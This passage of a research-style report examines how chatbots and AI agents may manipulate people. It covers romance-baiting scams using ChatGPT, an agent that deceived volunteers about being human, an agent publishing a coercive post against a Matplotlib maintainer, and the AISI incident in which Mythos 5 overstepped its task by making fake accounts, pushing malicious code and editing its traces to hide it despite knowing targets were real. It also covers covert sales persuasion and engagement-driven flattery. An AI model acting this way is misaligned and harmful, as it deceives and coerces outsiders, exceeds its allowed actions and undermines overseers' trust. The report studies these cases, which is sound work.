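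People don't need to like a chatbot for it to change their moral views either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants liked the chatbot that changed their judgements no more than they liked the control chatbot.

In the eight-week political trial, any extra effect on users who trusted the chatbot was too uncertain to show whether attachment gives a chatbot influence. Trusting a chatbot's answers also isn't the same as being attached to it.

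### What attachment can give a manipulator

Attachment could help a manipulator even if it doesn't make any single argument more convincing, because it seems to make people want more conversations, and each one is another chance to influence them. In the British trial, using a warm version for a month raised people's expectation of seeking AI companionship in future, but a single session did not. That effect might be enough for a provider that only wants to keep its users.

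People also tell a chatbot more about themselves as they use it, which could help it influence them. Across all versions in the British trial, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100, well above their scores for the other signs of attachment. This comfort rose among those who talked about personal matters relative to those who talked about politics, and the gap between the two groups more than doubled in four weeks. In the five-day trial, people revealed more about themselves with each session, and the increase was fastest when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

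However, a chatbot that wins people over by agreeing with them risks losing their attachment if it then tries to change their minds. Attachment might therefore help a manipulator most when the aim is to push someone further in a direction they already favour. The lonely man is already angry with his sister, so a chatbot trying to keep them apart could just go on agreeing with him.

There is also some evidence against this. In a separate study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral chatbot did. The study didn't test weeks of conversation, so it doesn't show whether repeated agreement would strengthen a grudge.

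A sycophantic chatbot might instead make people less likely to tell a friend about the problem. In another of their studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, and the researchers didn't check whether people then skipped the conversation.

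## Can an AI system run a deliberate campaign against one person?

Criminals already use AI to help run long campaigns against individuals. In one small experiment, an AI agent won more trust in a week than human operators did. But in the best-studied kind of fraud, people were still running the campaigns in 2025. In 2026, two AI agents pressured software developers without anyone telling them to, although humans had set up the conditions in both cases.

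### How romance-baiting fraud works

In romance-baiting fraud, a stranger befriends or courts the target online for weeks and then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, the majority of whom were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

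The gangs divide the work into three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers contact large numbers of strangers and find out who has money and who seems lonely, eager to talk and unsuspicious. They drop everyone else early because the next stage takes so much time. In the Line stage, a worker with a false identity becomes part of the target's daily routine for weeks or months. Once the worker has gained the target's trust, they must hand the target over to a senior specialist for the Sinker stage. The specialist shows the target fake profits and presses for larger and larger sums. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

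The Hook stage helps the gangs find the few people who might give in, so they don't need to be able to persuade just anyone. The lonely man with the chatbot would be a promising target if he had savings.

To see how much of this work a language model could do, Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of typing messages, often from a script. Language models do this kind of work well. The other 13% handled the final stage, as well as money laundering, management and the technical systems.

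The 87% is a share of staff in one division, and other gangs may be organised differently. It also isn't a share of costs, and the staff a model could replace are the cheapest in the organisation because many are forced to work there.

### What the gangs use AI for

Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI in late 2024, so their evidence on it comes from 34 of the 145 insiders. All 34 said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers mainly used it to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

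Translation may matter more than it sounds, because workers could use it to write fluently to people in Arabic, Spanish or French. A gang could then look for receptive targets in many more countries without hiring speakers of those languages.

Of the 34, fewer than 35% described attempts to go further, such as having one worker run several AI-written chats at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of gangs that had automated the Hook stage, but of none that had fully automated the Line stage or the whole fraud. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That fits the earlier estimate that a badly paid operator handling five chats costs about as much as a model with notes.

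The researchers think full automation is only a matter of time. Models are getting cheaper, and police can raid a compound full of workers more easily than they can shut down an automated operation. Those are good reasons to expect more automation, but the interviews can't show how soon it will come. The insiders thought the last stage was too important to hand to a machine, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work. So for a while, the most likely arrangement may be that AI wins the target's trust and a human takes the money.

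These interviews have the usual weaknesses of research on organised crime. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the 34 interviewees aren't a random sample of the industry. A gang's AI specialist may also exaggerate how useful the AI is. But low-level workers who had escaped had no obvious reason to invent their accounts of using ChatGPT every day.

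### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. They recruited volunteers from a university and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers didn't know that one of the partners was an AI agent.

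Both partners had false identities and followed a daily plan based on real scams, though the conversations stayed platonic. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their makers have since replaced. It kept a summary of each day's chat, and the researchers told it to deny being an AI. The human operators came from the same university, had six hours of training and did the chats as part of their regular work.

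On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. This stood in for the moment in a real scam when the target installs a fake investment platform.

The 22 people who finished the study trusted the agent more than the human. If people trusted both equally, a difference this large in the overall score would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The agent's lead was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and less certain for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076). When asked to install an app, about ten volunteers (46%) installed the agent's and about four (18%) installed the human's.

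With numbers this small, the difference in compliance could be luck. How likely that is depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 18% if none of them did. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with a different excuse, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app.

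The human operators were also a weak comparison. The AI agent did better than lightly trained university staff, but Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets.

Part of the agent's success may have come from how much attention it gave people. Volunteers sent it 70–80% of all their messages. They may have written to it more because they liked it, or come to like it because it kept the conversation going. One called it "a very good listener", and another said the experience was "almost addictive". A scammer would benefit either way, but if attention explains part of the result, a human who put in more time might have come closer to matching the agent.

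This result doesn't show that an agent could persuade someone to hand over their savings. Installing a free app is a small favour, and a person might do it for a friendly stranger but refuse to send them $20,000. The study lasted a week, whereas real scams often take months, which gives the target more time to become attached but also more time to notice inconsistencies or talk to a friend. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could get a stranger to reply. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than those who left.

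We also don't know whether the week of conversation made people more willing to install the app. Some people will install an app for anyone who asks politely, so the researchers would have needed a comparison group who received the same request on the first day.

The study gives better evidence that an AI agent can pass as human for a week with people who have no reason to suspect it. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. When the agent forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself twice, people accepted ordinary human excuses.

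When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know the answer. But if the signs were clear enough to recognise afterwards, a warning beforehand might have helped a lot. Targets may have to rely on their own suspicion, because the commercial safety filters the researchers tried didn't flag such conversations as fraud.

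### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In romance-baiting fraud, a human decides whom to target and what to take from them. An AI agent can also start pressuring someone no human chose.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected it, citing a rule that contributions must come from people, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described.

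In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also describes it as an attempt to coerce him. Fear of public shame isn't a reason to think that code is good, so the post fits the definition of manipulation fairly well, even though the agent was open about what it wanted.

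The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator denied starting the post or reading it before publication. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly short, and one left the response up to the agent. When the agent mentioned negative feedback, the operator apparently just told it to act more professionally.

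The operator still strongly influenced what happened. The agent followed a plain-English description of its personality that Shambaugh thinks was "primed for drama". The description contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

This account comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to blame the machine. According to Slashdot, Shambaugh put the chance that a human was pretending to be the AI at 5%. He thought the agent had most likely researched, written and published the post by itself. If he is right, the agent chose the target and the method after a human set its personality and let it act on its own.

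### Fake accounts in a government test

In a more elaborate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026 that involved finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and it then found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken actions against real people or organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of these runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

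In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. Willison, citing AISI's technical report, noted that one of the accounts posed as another user who supported the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

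An AI agent that can open accounts can pose as a unanimous group, which a chatbot in a private conversation usually can't do. Asch's experiments showed that people sometimes go along with such a group. A human can also pose as one, though keeping up several characters takes time.

A campaign may also continue after the agent that started it has stopped. One agent in the test posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

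Nobody at AISI had told the agent to deceive people, but staff had made it possible by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block misuse. They hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they hadn't thought models with safety training would need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

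Nobody was watching closely as it happened, either. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the episode with similar incidents at AI companies and said their shared failure was a lack of monitoring.

### Did the agent know its target was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, it was badly mistaken, but it wasn't knowingly trying to manipulate real people.

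Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. An agent on a long task regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task.

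With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So lack of information doesn't explain the behaviour. The model also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards finishing the task too strongly, but they didn't have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

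This finding matters for manipulation because a natural test is to ask a model whether it is wrong to deceive or pressure somebody, and Mythos 5 could answer correctly but still do it. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tried eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while each of the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

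Anthropic's later models hardly ever went that far, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, so they may have become either safer or better at recognising a test. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable model might get past such obstacles.

These percentages count attempts to deliver harmful code, and the researchers measured attempts to influence a person separately. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, in which breaking into systems is part of the task. An agent that answers customer complaints may be much less likely to treat a person as an obstacle.

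In both 2026 incidents, the agents also tried to get one decision from somebody they had barely interacted with, on public websites where other people could see what they were doing. That is quite unlike a month of conversation with a lonely person. In the AISI case, a maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment. UK AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. Romance scammers avoid such scrutiny by moving the target early to a private app, where nobody else is likely to see the messages.

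## Does advertising give AI companies a reason to manipulate users?

Advertising gives AI companies a reason to manipulate users, because advertisers pay more when a chatbot changes what people buy. But OpenAI puts ads below ChatGPT's answers and promises that they don't influence the answers. This separation matters because, in a large shopping experiment, a chatbot that listed sponsored products first hardly changed what people chose, but one that promoted them in its own words more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored product.

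### How the incentive works

Advertisers pay to get people to do things they might not otherwise do. They can pay for each person who sees an ad, each click, or results such as sales. The more closely payment is tied to sales, the more the company showing the ad earns by changing what users do. ChatGPT's ads have moved in that direction, and by the end of August 2026 most campaigns were bidding for clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

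To sell advertising based on its results, OpenAI has to know what people bought. According to The Keyword, the company's US privacy policy has disclosed since April 2026 that advertisers send it purchase data to measure how well ads work. These data give OpenAI quick feedback on whether an ad worked, which someone trying to change a person's politics usually lacks.

A chatbot also learns more about the buyer than a search engine does. Someone who wants a mattress might type two words into a search engine, but tell a chatbot about their bad back and tight budget. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) tells marketers that people explain their goals and limits, so ads can reach them in the moments that "shape decisions".

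The same assistant could both advise users and sell to them, and users may trust it more than they would trust a salesperson. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) uses the term "fake friend dilemma" for the risk that an assistant exploits this trust for other purposes.

An ad can make money honestly by telling someone about a product that suits them. But the company's interests conflict with the user's when the most profitable advice isn't the best advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots* gives the example of a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal one. Models don't reliably favour the user in such cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes how Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it.

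### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. The more expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the total at 83, but its own figures of 63 earlier countries and 26 new ones add up to 89. Lower figures elsewhere mostly reflect earlier dates. OpenAI counted just over 40 countries at the end of August.

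In OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, the company sets out five principles:

- Advertising supports its mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads don't influence answers, and they are separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells user data.
- Users control personalisation and can always avoid ads, by paying or by accepting lower limits.
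- OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience before revenue.

The software that picks ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the model that writes the answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the software turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, while a second language model reads the chat and suggests ads. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe in ordinary language who might want the product and when. In an example from *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026), a user asked how to build muscle, and ChatGPT's answer, which discussed protein, appeared with an ad for high-protein meal kits.

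The eligible ads then enter what Zhang and colleagues call a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In a typical such auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $1.00 and scores 0.8, while a gym bids $1.50 and scores 0.4. The meal-kit company wins by 0.80 to 0.60 and pays only what it needed to match the gym's 0.60, which is 0.60 ÷ 0.8, or $0.75. An advertiser can therefore win with a lower bid if its ad is more relevant, which gives OpenAI a reason to understand what the user wants.

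In OpenAI's design, the answer can influence which ad appears but not the reverse, because the model that writes the answers doesn't receive the ad unless the user chooses to share it.

Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT uses past conversations to choose ads, because the rules differ by region. In the United States, OpenAI has used past chats since the tests began, and according to its help page, this now depends on the user's settings for personalised ads and memory. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI introduced ads in late August without personalisation. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this European version, which uses the current topic, rough location and type of device. OpenAI must ask users to opt in before it uses anything more.

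OpenAI's own ad system can use chats that are kept private from advertisers. Ads probably shouldn't appear beside the lonely man's evening conversations about his sister, since OpenAI's ad policy excludes conversations "exhibiting vulnerable user–model interactions". But if he lives in the United States and has personalisation switched on, his past chats may affect the ads he sees when he asks about dinner. OpenAI says it takes "select signals" from past chats, but its help page doesn't make clear whether these can come from sensitive conversations.

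### What other companies do

Google puts ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). But in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its chatbot, the Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

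In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot that collects information this way can serve advertisers without ever mentioning a product.

Anthropic has refused ads and made a selling point of it. Its Super Bowl adverts in February 2026 included the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). The refusal is a business decision that Anthropic could reverse. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind about ads and that consumers have little reason to assume Anthropic won't do the same.

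### When the chatbot does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when the chatbot itself promotes products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

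The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, usually without telling them. So the sponsored books were, on average, no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after the truth came out |
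|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

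Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. The large jump came when the researchers told the model to persuade, while keeping the layout and catalogue the same. The five models didn't clearly differ, so Claude seems quite able to sell, even if its maker refuses ads.

Labels had surprisingly little effect. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be due to chance, although the margins of error also allow for a real reduction of about 12 points. The labelled group took part about two weeks later, in a second study, so the comparison is slightly less clean. Even so, more than half of the people who were warned and could see the labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to how the chatbot talked about the books.

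Hiding the sales pitch reduced its success by about 20 points, because the chatbot instructed to be subtle wrote less about the sponsored books and connected them to the reader's own tastes less often. It still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The score in the table is the average share of the books people named that were actually sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. When the chatbot openly persuaded without labels, only 22% noticed any favouritism, but they were usually right about which books. The score for the labelled group is hard to interpret because people may see a "Sponsored" label without thinking of it as bias.

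### Did people want the books?

Before revealing any sponsorship, the researchers let participants swap their book for $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot had really persuaded people, since they would otherwise have given up its recommendations more readily.

That seems to overstate the chatbot's influence. Roughly two-thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, even though the books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40. Most people evidently didn't care much which book they got, and such choices may be easy to change.

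The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall in the search group was small enough to be due to chance. People seem to mind a sales pitch more when it comes from something that was advising them. An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also found that participants considered ads inside a chatbot's answers manipulative once they learned about them.

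The label "manipulative" seems fair under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. A random draw decided which books were sponsored, so the chatbot's enthusiasm for them gave readers a false impression of which books would suit them. It almost always praised sponsored books in glowing terms, while it described the others flatly or added caveats. It rarely made outright false claims and mostly misled readers through selective emphasis.

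The models' success was more closely linked to faint praise for the alternatives than to praise for the sponsored book. The models chose tactics in response to each reader, so this doesn't prove that faint praise caused that success. If it did, that would help explain why labels failed, since a label on a sponsored book doesn't warn readers about the chatbot's descriptions of the others.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake. Suppose a company earned $1 whenever somebody chose a sponsored product. For every 100 shoppers, it would make about $27 by listing those products first and $61 by having the chatbot promote them. Labelling the promotion would reduce that to about $56, and hiding it, to about $41. On these figures, a company that has its chatbot promote products would earn more by labelling the promotion than by hiding it.

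Real purchases would probably produce smaller differences than the experiment did. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and nobody had to spend their own money. The catalogue came from lists of the best books of the past two decades, so even a badly advised reader was likely to get something decent. Somebody choosing a pension would have more to lose and more reason to check. But a real advertiser could pick products that suited each user, whereas the experiment promoted books at random.

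The experiment also covers only one purchase in a session of about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens when an assistant recommends a product to someone it has helped for months. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could build trust and strengthen the effect, or could make people suspicious. Someone who has bought several bad products on a chatbot's advice has evidence against it that a first-time user lacks, but only if the products' faults become obvious.

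### Has anyone checked the separation?

If the model's persuasion is what changes people's choices, ChatGPT's main safeguard is keeping its answers separate from its ads. The published evidence supports part of OpenAI's promise to do this.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first detailed audit of ads in ChatGPT, by Emma Lurie and three colleagues. They created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers. Accounts that simulated people from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads, and the odds of an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income. The researchers couldn't tell why, and the pattern doesn't show that anyone was targeting poorer people.

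Ads are much more common when people ask about buying things. In Search Engine Land's *Study*, the marketing company SE Ranking found that ChatGPT showed ads for 26% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts, and that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like form of search, showed them for 29% of commercial queries.

The audit shows where the ads were, but it doesn't appear to have tested whether the answers changed to suit advertisers, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published such a test. A researcher could ask ChatGPT the same questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, and compare its answers about that company with those about similar companies that don't advertise. Counting how often the answers mention the advertiser wouldn't be enough, because the chatbots in the book experiment also praised the advertiser's competitors less strongly.

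Advertising can also reach the model without OpenAI selling it a place in the answers. A chatbot can connect to outside tools, for instance to look up prices, and it reads the text they send back. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that some of these tools already put ads in that text. An assistant that browses the web can also read ads on the pages it visits. The model might ignore these ads or mention that they are ads, but keeping ads separate from answers then no longer depends on OpenAI's ad system alone.

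### Will money wear down the rules?

Zoë Hitzig, who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the tests began. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, which SiliconANGLE summarises. She says people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had "no ulterior agenda", and she worries that advertising now gives the company a reason to use what they said. She doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves.

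Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent, which promised users control over their data in its early years and, in her account, abandoned those promises as it grew.

Events since then give her argument some support. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August and began to allow some health and finance ads. In February the company had ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its help page now refers to "sensitive topics, including personal health", and OpenAI lets approved health and finance companies advertise elsewhere. The company also plans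 to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, but hasn't explained what that means.

But OpenAI still promises that ads don't influence answers, which is the rule that matters most for manipulation. Letting a bank advertise below a budgeting question is very different from letting it write the reply. Companies also revise their advertising rules for ordinary reasons, particularly in a programme's first year.

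OpenAI is under financial pressure. Internal documents projected that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In August, ads were bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, or at most about a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. The ads also don't seem to work very well yet. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click from ChatGPT would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as Google's ads, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that most advertisers in the US data saw no sales from visits that came through ChatGPT ads.

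OpenAI could respond by cutting its prices or matching ads to people better, neither of which requires manipulation. It could also bring the ads closer to the advice, which the book experiment suggests would be the most effective change.

### What defenders of advertising can reply

Altman's main reply to critics is that ads let people who can't afford a subscription use AI. This is a serious benefit, and many people would reasonably choose an assistant with clearly labelled ads over no assistant. Hitzig calls this a false choice, since a company could use profits from some customers to pay for others' access, or accept outside oversight of how it uses people's data. Those arrangements might work, but the first requires enough profit to share, which OpenAI doesn't have.

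A second reply is that users' trust is worth more to OpenAI than any one advertiser. People use ChatGPT because they think it is trying to help, and they can switch to a rival that promotes itself as ad-free. In March the company reported that its ad tests had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But OpenAI did the measuring itself, and the ads it tested stay outside the answers, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if it moved them inside.

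A company's interest in keeping its users' trust protects them only from manipulation they are likely to discover. Few people in the book experiment noticed the hidden sales pitch, but a company with 100,000 advertisers would find it hard to sell influence over answers secretly, because it would have to tell the advertisers what they were buying. A less obvious danger is that the company could train its model to write answers that bring in more advertising revenue, without selling any particular answer to anyone.

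dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, objects that OpenAI's principles describe its current approach and don't bind it in future. The post, on the website of the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertising gives the company a second customer whose interests will eventually come first. That may be too pessimistic, since advertisers have no use for a chatbot that people have stopped using. But a company can make its answers somewhat worse for users before many of them leave, especially if they can't tell that the answers have changed.

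Replacing ads with subscriptions would remove the advertiser's influence, but it wouldn't align the company's interests with the user's. Even dfewer accepts that a business funded by its users makes the most profit by satisfying them just "enough to keep them paying". If the lonely man paid for an ad-free plan, nobody would use his conversations to sell him a mattress, but his chatbot's maker would still profit if he felt unable to cancel.

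## Can training for engagement or approval produce manipulation that nobody intended?

Training a chatbot to win approval can teach it to manipulate people even if nobody intended that. Researchers have shown this in experiments with simulated users, where the trained models lied to users and encouraged their harmful habits. In products with real users, similar training has produced flattery and some odd behavior, but the published evidence doesn't show anything as bad as what happened in the simulations.

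### How a score can reward changing the user

Suppose a company scores its chatbot on users' reactions, such as whether they give a reply a thumbs-up or come back the next day. Training makes the chatbot repeat whatever raised the score. The company hopes this will make the chatbot more helpful, but a reaction depends on the user as well as the reply, so the chatbot can also raise its score by making the user easier to please.

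Invented numbers can illustrate the lonely man's case. Each evening's conversation gets a score between 0 and 1. If the chatbot is honest about his quarrel with his sister, every evening scores 0.6. If it flatters him, the first evening scores only 0.5 because he finds the flattery slightly excessive. But the flattery makes him dependent on the chatbot, so every later evening scores 0.9.

| Evenings that count towards the total | Honesty | Flattery |
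|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

Training that looks at one evening at a time favours honesty, while training that looks at two or more favours flattery.

Designers often make later rewards count for less, by multiplying them by a factor g (between 0 and 1) for each session of delay. If the conversations go on without limit, the totals are:

Honesty: 0.6 + 0.6g + 0.6g² + … = 0.6 ÷ (1 − g)

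Flattery: 0.5 + 0.9g + 0.9g² + … = 0.5 + 0.9g ÷ (1 − g)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − g) gives 0.6 for honesty and 0.5 + 0.4g for flattery, so flattery scores higher when g is above 0.25, meaning that tomorrow's conversation counts for more than a quarter as much as today's. Systems meant to plan ahead normally use a much higher value of g.

The example makes two doubtful assumptions, that flattery makes him dependent and that dependence raises later scores. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives some support to the second. Among 439 people who answered two surveys, those who used social chatbots more intensively at first also reported more engagement later. But people who like chatbots may keep liking them whatever the chatbots do.

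Flattery also need not lower the score at the start. If the man enjoyed it straight away and the first evening scored 0.7, even training on single replies would favour it. Most of the evidence about chatbots concerns this simpler case.

### An idea from recommender systems

Researchers described this problem for systems that recommend news and videos before most people had used a chatbot. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a system scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Such a system can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its audience, either by altering people's interests or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

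A system that learns only from the next click can't learn that today's article affects next week's clicks. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to influence those later clicks hidden, because it exists but training doesn't expose the system to it. They found that developers can expose it by accident through the way they choose between versions of a system. In one common method, developers train several versions side by side and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A version that happens to change its users in ways that bring more clicks gets copied, even though it never learned to plan ahead. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than those trained without this selection. The researchers built the simulation so that some drift would happen anyway, so the result shows only that this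 kind of selection can increase drift.

Chatbot companies select between versions too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on single replies but judged each new version in a seven-day test on real users. With the numbers for the lonely man, training on single evenings would favour honesty, but a flattering version that arose by chance would win a week-long test by 5.9 to 4.2. Meta's results don't show that a flattering version has been selected this way, but training on single replies isn't enough to rule it out.

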